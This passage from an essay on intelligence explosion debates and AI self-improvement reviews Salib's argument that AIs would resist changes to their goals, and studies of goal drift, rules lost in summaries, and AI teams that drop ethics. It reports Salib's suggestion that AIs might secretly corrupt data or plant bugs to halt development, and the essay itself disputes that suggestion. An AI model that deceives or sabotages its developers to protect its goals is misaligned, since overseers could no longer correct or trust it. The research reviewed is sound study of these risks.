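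Both explanations fit what happened to Engelbart, so his case does not decide between them, but it does show that having the right idea early is not enough. Hanson's doubt that one project would get far ahead of the rest also applies to AI laboratories, which buy chips from outside and learn from one another's published work. He still expected AI to speed up the whole economy enormously, mainly through software copies of human minds that companies could produce as easily as computers. In his model, the world economy would double in a month to a year, instead of roughly every 15 years.

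### Growth from unchanged brains

Yudkowsky set out his case at greater length in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He began with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A reaction dies out if *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is below 1. In Fermi's reactor, *k* was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes.

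The chain reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second if all the neutrons had been released immediately. About 0.6% of them came later, from the breakdown of other atoms, and the reaction could not grow without them. Yudkowsky used *k* to describe how much further improvement each improvement leads to, though he did not claim that minds behave like uranium. He compared slow steps, such as building a chip factory, to the late neutrons. An AI that could improve by rewriting its own code would not have to wait for those steps.

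The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for many decades, which suggests that *k* is slightly above 1. But although people made compounding gains through farming, science and computers, they could not use those gains to get larger brains, faster neurons or better basic mental processes. An AI could use its gains to improve all three, so Yudkowsky expected its growth to be far steeper than ours.

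Yudkowsky's premise that human brains stayed the same is nearly right. Human genes changed after farming began, and reading and schooling changed individual brains, but nobody could redesign a brain and then use it to design a better one. A more serious problem is that people did reinvest in the number of brains, because better farming fed more people. The world's population has grown more than a thousandfold since farming began. Some of the growth that Yudkowsky credits to unchanged brains came from having many more of them, as Kremer's model of population and technology implies.

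In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined a *collective superintelligence* as a large number of smaller minds, organised so that together they vastly outperform any existing thinking system in many fields. He thought humanity today might already come close to this by Ice Age standards, because there are many more people and they communicate much better. A collective superintelligence would be best at work that divides into parts, such as building a spacecraft, and worse at problems that one mind has to hold all at once.

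Yudkowsky thinks adding more minds is the weakest way to invest in intelligence, below making minds faster or larger, which he ranks below designing them better. One researcher working for ten years can build on each result before starting on the next, while ten researchers working for one year cannot. He also cited Kasparov's win over the World team, but later conceded that Kasparov's access to the team's message board weakened the example. The chip industry needed 18 times as many researchers to keep a steady pace. This could mean that crowds are inefficient, as Yudkowsky thinks, or that the problems became harder, in which case a better mind would run into them too.

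### Chimpanzees and people

Yudkowsky looked to human evolution for evidence about better brains. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees' brains, but he thinks most of the difference in ability comes from how they work rather than their size, since evolution can enlarge an organ fairly quickly. He saw no sign that improvement became harder along the way, as evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took to get from the ape-like *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

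He also argued from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. Suppose a mutation let the brain do the same thinking on 19%. If extra thinking were of little use, natural selection would favour a smaller brain that did the same work with less energy. But over the last few million years our ancestors' brains became much larger as well as more efficient, so extra thinking must have been well worth the energy it used. Similarly, when lighting became cheap, people used far more of it.

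Human brains did not keep growing, and they are now somewhat smaller than in the Ice Age. Yudkowsky accepts that the benefits of larger brains may have levelled off recently, but he means benefits to survival and reproduction, which matter little to an AI laboratory.

The comparison with chimpanzees also combines several human advantages. There are far more people than chimpanzees, and people can pass on what they learn. Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody can credit the Moon landing entirely to better brains and also entirely to writing. The toddlers in Herrmann and colleagues' tests beat the chimpanzees only at social tasks, so a small change that let people accumulate knowledge might have had an enormous but one-time effect.

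Vinding (2020) makes this objection in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*. He thinks that people, unlike chimpanzees, can understand things through concepts, and that going from none of this ability to some can happen only once. He quotes Hanson's answer to the idea that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, which is that goldfish have no theory of minds, whereas people have several sciences that study them.

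The human precedent is also only one case. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* suggests looking at other species of different intelligence that live side by side, such as chimpanzees and leopards. Chimpanzees do not control what happens to leopards the way people control what happens to chimpanzees. A gap in intelligence does not always give the cleverer side control, and may do so only where that side can also accumulate tools. An AI trained on human writing would already be able to accumulate tools.

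### Chollet's objection

In November 2017 Chollet published an essay arguing that an intelligence explosion was impossible. Yudkowsky answered it almost passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he worked.

Chollet began by denying that general intelligence exists. He cited a theorem, known as "no free lunch", which proves that no method does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. A human brain in an octopus's body, he suggested, might not survive for long. Yudkowsky replied that the real world contains only a small and orderly selection of all possible problems. He used an old rule for predicting a coin that may be biased:

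chance of heads = (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

The rule puts the chance of another head at 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and at about two-thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. It works for any biased coin, even if the bias isn't given in advance, so it is more general than a rule that always predicts 73% heads. People are more general still, because they would notice a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails. Yudkowsky is clearly right that the theorem does not prevent a machine from being more general than people.

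Chollet next argued that very clever people do not take over the world. If problem-solving power came mainly from the brain, he reasoned, people with extremely high IQs would have extraordinary control over their lives, and they do not. Yudkowsky answered that all human brains have nearly the same design, so the gap between an average person and John von Neumann, whom many colleagues thought the cleverest person alive, is tiny compared with what is possible. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero became better than any human at the board game Go after three days of playing against itself, which showed that the best human players had not reached the limits of the game.

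That refutes Chollet's inference, but Go is an unusually favourable example. The program had the exact rules and could play millions of games inside a computer. A scientist testing whether a drug works has to give it to patients and wait.

Chollet's central claim was that human intelligence is mostly outside the brain, in books, tools and other people. He wrote that a clever person raised in the jungle "is but a hairless ape". The history of writing and schooling largely supports this claim about people, but Yudkowsky questioned what it implies for machines. He argued that children may need other people to develop only because other people were always there, so humans never evolved to develop without them. Language models have provided a better answer since 2017, because developers train them on a large part of what civilisation has written down. A new model therefore starts with much of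 what Chollet thought a lone mind would lack, though not with factories, legal rights or the know-how that nobody has written down.

Finally, Chollet argued that civilisation already improves itself, but at a roughly linear pace because something always becomes a bottleneck. His example was physics, which did not advance much faster from 1950 to 2000 than from 1900 to 1950, although far more people worked on it. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky cited world economic output, which has grown exponentially, but he broadly agreed that science had not sped up much recently and blamed badly run institutions. The evidence on chips supports Chollet more than the reply implies, because exponential progress in chips took ever more researchers.

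Chollet went too far when he wrote that human brains had never been "a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, with ordinary access to computers, and guessed that progress might speed up only 50-fold. By Amdahl's law, even a 50-fold speedup requires about 98% of the work to be thinking. If researchers spent a fifth of their time waiting for experiments to run, progress could speed up at most fivefold. They could choose smaller experiments to reduce the wait, but neither man knew how much of the time was spent waiting. That share matters more than most of the other points they disputed.

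### Overtaking people and their tools

Jebari and Lundborg reach a conclusion close to Chollet's using the idea of techne, which includes a person's tools. People differ fairly little in intelligence, so if only intelligence mattered, a machine might pass the least and the most intelligent people in quick succession. But people differ much more in techne, so a machine might soon do better than someone with no equipment, yet take far longer to overtake a chemist with a laboratory. Jebari and Lundborg expect a prolonged transition, which would allow human organisations to control AI, and they recommend working on ways to do so.

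How long the transition takes also depends on how fast the machines improve. Suppose the best-equipped people have 1,000 times the techne of the worst-equipped. A machine would cross that range in about ten years if its techne doubled every year, but in about ten months if it doubled every month. A wide range of human techne is therefore reassuring only if machines improve slowly, which is what the argument was meant to show.

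In *Why computers won't make themselves smarter* (2021), the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang also doubts that a mind can make itself much smarter. He imagines a human version, in which someone with a high enough IQ works out how to give another person a higher one, and so on. Nobody, however clever, has done this. He compares self-improving AI to a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. A good compiler can translate its own code and run faster afterwards, but doing it again gains nothing. He sees recursive self-improvement as something civilisation does, through inventions such as Arabic numerals that help people think.

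The compiler example is accurate but narrow, because a compiler applies fixed rules and cannot look for new ones. A person cannot raise another's IQ by 50 points partly because nobody can edit a brain, whereas engineers can edit AI models and have made each generation more capable than the last.

### AI as normal technology

In April 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor moved the argument from inventing AI to using it. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, compares AI with electricity and the internet. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to spread as those technologies did, though they also expect it to transform society.

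In their account, an advance in AI passes through four stages. Researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, individuals learn to use the products, and organisations change their rules and structure to suit. Each stage has its own speed limit. American air traffic control, for example, still uses technology from the mid-twentieth century, although this is well known to be costly. Similarly, the economic historian Paul David argued in 1990 that American factories gained little productivity from electricity until the 1920s, about 40 years after Edison's power station opened, because owners first had to redesign their buildings around small electric motors.

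Narayanan and Kapoor divide intelligence into capability and power, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) explains, and expect people and organisations to keep most of the power. Their view of human ability resembles Chollet's. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that people are special because of their mastery of tools, including AI, rather than their biology. Better AI can therefore make people more capable. Apart from games such as chess, they thought there were few real tasks in which AI would far surpass people with good tools. They predicted, for example, that AI would not meaningfully beat trained teams at forecasting elections.

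They thought recursive self-improvement would not change much, because most of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI. They also thought researchers were nowhere near achieving it.

Critics of *AI as Normal Technology* mostly accept that AI will spread gradually. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, concedes that the paper is probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but objects that gradual effects do not make AI like earlier technologies, since a new species could also spread gradually. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* points out that when machines replaced muscle, people moved to work that used their brains, and asks what they will move to when machines replace brains. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), expect AI to substitute for human researchers, which electricity and the internet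 could not do, and so to compress decades of progress into years or months.

In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Farrell and Shalizi go further than Narayanan and Kapoor, arguing that the great transformation began with the Industrial Revolution and that AI is its latest stage. Markets and bureaucracies let millions of people act together by reducing a complicated world to a few simple signals, such as prices and statistics. Language models similarly summarise patterns in what people have written and let others use them.

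Every summary leaves something out, and the choice of what to omit can favour one group. Grain dealers in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted wheat into a few grades so that buyers did not have to inspect each load. The owners of the grain stores then mixed good wheat with bad until it just qualified for a higher grade, at the farmers' expense. Farrell and Shalizi expect AI to create similar conflicts. They also doubt that it can replace bureaucracies, because officials constantly have to balance aims that no formula can compare.

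They are probably right that these conflicts deserve more attention, but their essay is less convincing as a guide to what AI can do. They describe models as statistical summaries that cope worse with rare or new situations, and Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argued in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that treating models mainly as intelligent agents is a mistake. A summary of existing text would not be expected to settle questions that nobody had answered.

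### The evidence by December 2026

By late 2026 AI was settling such questions regularly. In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, containing solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems, according to Retraction Watch. In November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. Its system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day, according to The Quantum Insider.

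Narayanan and Kapoor's list of tasks in which AI would far surpass people therefore looks too short. But mathematics resembles Go in that software can check many proofs, and nobody has to wait for a crop to grow or a patient to recover, so Chollet's bottlenecks should matter least there.

AI research is a better test of self-improvement, because AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. In November 2026, METR, which had timed programmers in 2025, published an assessment of Anthropic using internal company data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help others accelerate.

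This counts against Chollet's claim that brains were never a bottleneck, and against Narayanan and Kapoor's view in 2025 that self-improvement was a long way off. But a doubling is modest compared with how much of the code AI writes. If AI did its share of the work instantly, a twofold gain would mean that the remaining work, such as running experiments and deciding what to try, still took about half of the original research time. We can't tell from the estimate how quickly that half will shrink.

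It does not fit Yudkowsky's early prediction well either. In *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008) he expected a process that improves itself either to level off or to explode, with almost no chance of progress at a human scale. In 2013 he allowed for a narrow range in between, where a mind would make slow but significant progress while moving towards an explosion. Laboratories in 2026 might be in that range, but people still direct the research, so they do not yet cleanly test what happens when a machine improves itself. As Hanson expected, no laboratory has left its rivals far behind.

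Outside the laboratories, Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast has held up well. Fortune, citing Census Bureau figures, reported in December 2026 that a quarter of American businesses used AI. Gallup found that 16% of American employees used it at work every day. In a McKinsey survey from August, the share of companies that saw any effect of AI on operating profit was still 37%. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, American output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, at the low end of its range over the previous two years.

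These figures are weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, because faster research inside a few companies may not raise a country's productivity at first. They are better evidence that capable machines take time to transform an economy. If both trends continue, the leading laboratories will have far more capable systems before most businesses have learned to use the current ones.

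## Whether an AI could grow as people did and keep its goals

I. J. Good assumed that a machine able to design a better machine would do so. An AI that cared about its present goals might choose not to, because the better machine could have different ones. Growing as people did, through notes, tools and helpers, would then seem safer, as long as the AI's goals survived the process.

### Why an AI might refuse to improve itself

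The law professor Peter Salib circulated this argument in 2023 and published it as *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024). People worry about building an AI more capable than themselves because they cannot be sure of giving it the goals they intend (the problem of *alignment*), and a capable agent with other goals would compete with them for resources. Salib argues that an AI faces the same danger from its own successor. He writes that an AI would "fear" improvement, meaning only that a goal-seeking system would act as if it did.

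Suppose an AI that makes paper clips builds a stronger AI to collect steel. The steel collector may take apart the computers the first AI runs on. Giving the stronger AI the same goal may not help. If each AI's goal covers only the clips it makes itself, the stronger AI is a rival to the first.

An AI and its successor could be trained with the same scoring rule and still have different goals, because an AI does not always end up wanting what its training rewarded. Salib cites an experiment in which a program was rewarded for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce during training. When researchers moved the program to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest. An AI trained to make paper clips might come to care about bending wire, while its successor discovers that casting clips is cheaper and comes to care about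 casting. The first AI would consider the successor a failure, even though it makes more clips.

The first AI would have to copy over the goals it actually has. Training spreads those goals across billions of *weights*, the numbers inside a model that determine how it responds, and nobody knows how to read the goals out reliably. Omohundro thought that a self-improving system would begin by making its goals explicit. Salib thinks this would be about as hard for the AI as alignment is for people.

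Whether an AI would choose not to improve itself depends on three abilities: to improve itself, to see the risk in doing so, and to align the improved version. Salib considers the six orders in which these abilities could appear.

| Order of appearance | What the AI does | Danger to people, at first sight |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Improve, see risk, align | Improves for a while, then stops until it can align | Moderate |
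| 2. Improve, align, see risk | Improves without stopping | High |
| 3. See risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align | Low |
| 4. See risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| 5. Align, see risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| 6. Align, improve, see risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks the third order is by far the most likely, because easier abilities should appear first. Most people can follow the argument that powerful AI is dangerous, only a few can improve on the best systems, and nobody has solved alignment. The last three orders are likely only if alignment is easier than improving AI, and in that case people would probably solve alignment soon. He therefore predicted that AI progress would level off at roughly human ability, at least if the choice were up to the AIs.

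Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the opposite view in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* argues that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, since being smarter helps with almost any aim. Both sides accept that such an AI's goals would matter to it, but they disagree about how much improving itself would put those goals at risk.

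Progress has not levelled off. METR's estimate that AI help was speeding up Anthropic's research suggests that models were helping to create their successors. This is consistent with Salib's argument, since he allowed that people might press on regardless. But it makes an AI's incentives less important, because companies decide when to train the next model. Salib suggested that AIs might stop companies by secretly corrupting data or adding bugs, and thought this could save humanity from itself. But an AI that deceives its developers to protect its goals is one of the outcomes they most want to prevent.

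### Gans's model

The economist Joshua Gans had reached a similar conclusion in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017). In his model economy, strong agents take resources from weaker ones, and a paper-clip AI starts with no strength. Gans assumes that an AI can improve only by switching on other, specialised AIs, and that becoming stronger requires a specialist in gaining power.

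That specialist would end up stronger than the AI that switched it on. It would use everything it had to gain more power, and nobody would make paper clips. The paper-clip AI therefore does better by never switching it on, though it would still switch on a research specialist, which cannot seize anything.

Gans asked whether the paper-clip AI could order the specialist to stop once it had gathered enough. He thought the specialist could never be certain that it had finished, so it would have a reason to continue. He left open a second objection: if an AI can learn and change while binding itself to its original goals, it does not need a separate specialist, and the danger returns. Salib calls Gans's assumptions debatable and does not rely on them.

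### Copies and faster hardware

An AI could try to avoid the problem by not retraining anything. Salib doubts that even this is safe. Exact copies would have identical goals, but a goal such as "bend as much metal as I can" refers to whoever has it, so copies with that goal would compete with one another. He expects such goals to be common, because training usually rewards a system for what it does itself. Copies that did agree might still behave badly as a group, as companies and governments sometimes do.

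An AI could run on faster hardware without changing its code, but to become much faster it might have to build a chip factory, which people could notice. Speed could also change what the AI wants. Salib borrows Bostrom's example of a simulated human brain that runs far faster than a real one. The simulation would find the physical world painfully slow, and might come to solve problems and spend its time quite differently from the person it was copied from.

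Readers of a shorter version on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, thought he had underrated the safer options. One pointed out that people already take stimulants and train themselves in new habits without much fear. A mind running on chips could switch to faster processors or add a calculator and a search engine. Others suggested deleting each copy when it finished its task, training narrow AIs to act as "fingers", or improving in small steps and restoring a backup if the goals changed.

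Salib agreed that some of these steps carry less risk but expected smaller gains from them. He also objected that an AI whose goals had changed would not want to restore a backup. The AI could leave an unchanged copy in charge of the backups, but that copy would still need a way to detect the change. His claim about smaller gains is harder to accept, because people gained nearly all their modern power from additions of this kind.

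### What notes do to a model

A language model's response depends on its weights and on the text it is working from, including its instructions and any notes. Developers usually leave the weights fixed while a model is in use, though its notes can still change what it does. With its weights fixed, the model keeps the same "brain" more exactly than any person has, since an engineer could check that every number was unchanged.

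Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent work on programming problems for three rounds and write down strategies that helped. Before this, the underlying model refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. When given the notes, it refused 54.4%, although its weights had not changed. The advice about finishing programming tasks had apparently made the model more willing to finish any task.

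The same researchers also gave leading models records of past cases in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. In more than 60% of tests, the models copied the shortcut even though it harmed the user or the business. An AI medical assistant told someone who had been shot to breathe deeply. The researchers wrote these records by hand, so the tests show that such records can mislead a model, but not how often this would happen in practice.

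Notes can also leave things out. A long task produces more text than a model can read at once, so the software running the model periodically replaces older text with a summary. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and after some unrelated work asked them to do what the rule forbade.

| What the model could see | Share of tests in which it broke the rule |
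|---|---|
| Its full history, including the rule | 0% |
| A summary of its history | 30% |
| A history that never included the rule | 47% |
| A summary, with the rule copied back in | 0% |

Models never broke a rule that was still in the summary, but broke 38% of those that were missing. After summarising, the violation rate rose by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organisation, but by only 6 points for rules that training already teaches, such as not disclosing someone's social security number. Learned values and core motives differ in a similar way in people, though the drop in the coding agent's refusals suggests that notes can weaken trained rules too.

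Copying the rule back took about 47 *tokens*, the word fragments that models read and write. Protecting a rule therefore takes little text if someone knows in advance that it matters, but founders who wrote rules for their successors found it hard to predict which rules would matter. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes a related failure, in which agents return to an earlier task and stop following the safety rules that applied to it.

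### Tests of drift over long tasks

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether AI agents keep to an assigned goal under pressure to abandon it. They put models in charge of a simulated investment fund and told them, for example, to minimise the carbon emissions of its holdings. The models then received news articles and emails that encouraged them to pursue profit but didn't order them to change goals. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (roughly 75,000 words), but every model drifted to some extent.

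Drift was worse when the agent had first spent a long time on another goal as a temporary step. An agent told to make money now to cut emissions later sometimes kept making money when it was time to cut emissions. Similarly, organisations that start raising funds for a cause can end up putting fundraising ahead of the cause.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. All the models except the older GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift over 30 rounds. The researchers then had the models take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had managed while drifting from its goal, and showed them its record. Several continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted it consistently across the tests. In another test, the researchers reversed the written instructions partway through, and two models kept pursuing the old goal. These models seem to have taken their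 goals partly from the record of earlier behaviour, though each test used only ten runs.

Drift from an instruction can be a change for the better. Menon and colleagues also told models to put insured patients first in a hospital queue, while messages and patient deaths pushed them to put the sickest first. A model that drifted toward putting the sickest first would have done what most doctors think is right.

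Agents keep to their goals much better when nothing tempts them away. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), they spent hours building browser games, with around a thousand model calls each and several rounds of summarising. An AI reviewer judged that 96% to 100% of sampled steps still served the assigned game. The few real violations mostly broke instructions about how to work, such as starting to code when told only to plan.

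This fits Chen's results, because summaries are meant to keep a task going. An agent can remember the game it has to build and forget the restrictions that came with it. An AI that grew by keeping notes might therefore keep its main goal and lose the limits on how to pursue it, unless someone stored those limits separately.

### Tools and copies

Calculators and databases are the safest additions because they have no aims that could conflict with the user's. An AI with fixed weights also cannot lose its skill at arithmetic by relying on a calculator, the way Norwegian conscripts may have.

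But a tool can contain mistakes or serve someone else's aims. Shao and colleagues found that agents made and reused tools with possible security holes in more than 76% of cases. When offered malicious tools from outside, the agents failed to reject them nearly 93% of the time. A flawed or malicious tool could work against an AI's goals without changing them.

Copies resemble their original more closely than children resemble their parents, because two copies of a model begin with the same weights and differ only in what they read afterwards. Salib's worry about rivalry between copies applies most strongly to a system whose goal is to maximise its own output, and seems to apply less to today's assistants, which developers mostly train to help whoever is using them. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes, so a copy is a weaker check on its original than a colleague with a different education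 would be.

### Organisations made of one model

The next step is to give copies different jobs. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude models with teams of them on 12 tasks. Ten were consulting problems based on real cases in which American regulators had punished a company. The other two were recommending news articles and deciding which patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In each task, breaking ethical guidelines could improve business results.

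Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 did better than a single model on the business goals and worse on the ethical ones. The table shows how much lower teams scored on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5, a newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Every member of a team had the same weights, so the difference came from how they worked together. The teams failed in ways that human organisations also do. A manager split each task into parts, and the member responsible for cost estimates, for example, did not consider whether the whole plan was fair. Members stopped emailing colleagues who raised ethical concerns. Reviewers often approved work after running the existing tests.

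Better training closed most of the gap in two settings but not in the third, and Shen and colleagues found no general gap for two GPT models. An organisation of copies can therefore behave much like its members, but we can't assume it will without testing the organisation itself.

### Amplifying a trusted person

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has proposed using many AI helpers to make one trusted person more capable. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) called this *iterated amplification* in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. It is meant to help people supervise work that is too complicated for them to judge directly.

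*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), by Evan Hubinger, describes the simplest version. A person answers questions with help from a model, and developers train the model to imitate the answers they produce together. The person then works with the improved model, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose that the first model answers as well as the person working alone, and that the person answers each hard question by asking the model five smaller ones. The first combined answer then contains six people's worth of work, one from the person and five from the model. Once the model can imitate answers like that, the next combined answer contains 1 + 5 × 6 = 31 people's worth, and the two after that contain 156 and 781. If the person's aims guided every piece, the result should in theory be a far more capable version of the same person with the same aims, which is also the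 hope behind the human precedent.

Christiano and colleagues reported that the method could learn complex behaviour efficiently, but they tested it on algorithmic problems, where values hardly matter. The method also depends on whether people and models can split questions up well. The research organisation Ought (2020) tested this with arguments about film reviews. Each participant judged one step of an argument without seeing the review or the other steps. Checking steps separately caught some of the bad arguments, while judging the final claim alone did no better than chance.

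The research group EleutherAI had GPT-3, a 2020 language model, work through nested arithmetic one step at a time. With one level of nesting, it got 66% right, against 15% when it answered directly. With three levels, it got 17% right, against 2%. Splitting the problems into steps helped, but mistakes accumulated because every step had to be correct. If a task were split into 781 pieces and each were right 99.9% of the time, all of them would be right only about 46% of the time.

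Splitting a question can also hide the answer's purpose, as it did in the AI consulting teams. Each cycle changes the model's weights, so Salib's problem applies again. A model that imitates a person's answers well may still have learned something other than the person's aims. Hubinger's version therefore has the person, with the model's help, inspect the new model during training.

### How people differ from AI systems

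People never had the choice that Salib describes, because nobody could redesign their own brain. The fact that they kept the same brains is therefore no evidence that an AI would turn down a redesign to protect its goals. Most progress in AI has come from training new weights. An AI company can also do both, by giving a model better tools one month and replacing it the next.

In other respects, an AI could go further than people did without changing its weights. It takes about twenty years to raise and educate an engineer, while a company can copy a trained model in minutes. The models in *3D GameDev Arena* wrote about 30 tokens a second. That is about 110 bits per second, by the same calculation that gives 10 for a fast typist, and running many copies multiplies the total. People reached the Moon despite slow communication and the need to educate every newcomer for years, so an AI without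 those limits might gain a great deal before it needed better weights.

Unlike lamps and printing presses, an AI's helpers may have aims of their own. People faced that problem whenever they hired someone, and dealt with it through contracts, supervision and trust. An AI could avoid some of it by using copies of itself as helpers, but the more the copies learn separately, the more they resemble ordinary employees.

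Human institutions also needed people at every step. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and five colleagues argue that this need kept economies, cultures and governments partly tied to human interests. Companies had to attract workers and customers, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does most of the work, institutions could drift away from what people want even if no AI tries to seize power.

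Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has objected that this is unlikely if people can easily align AI systems with their own interests, because they could use those systems to defend themselves. Kulveit and his colleagues think competition would put anyone who insisted on keeping people involved at a disadvantage. Evidence about governments that depend little on taxpayers is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth was associated with less democracy, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found no general effect. Depending on people doesn't guarantee treating them well either, since plantation owners depended on enslaved workers and treated them brutally.

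These institutions also matter because an AI would gain much of its power through them, and people rely on them too. The AI might keep its own goals perfectly while the institutions stopped serving anyone else's goals.

Humanity never had one goal to preserve. People in 1500 wanted many different things, often at each other's expense, and churches, markets and schools later helped change what many people valued. Salib's paper-clip maker cares mainly about bending wire, so it could judge a successor by whether the successor cared about the same thing. A model trained on human writing and then on a long list of principles may be closer to the human case, with many values that it weighs differently in different situations and no single goal to check a successor against.
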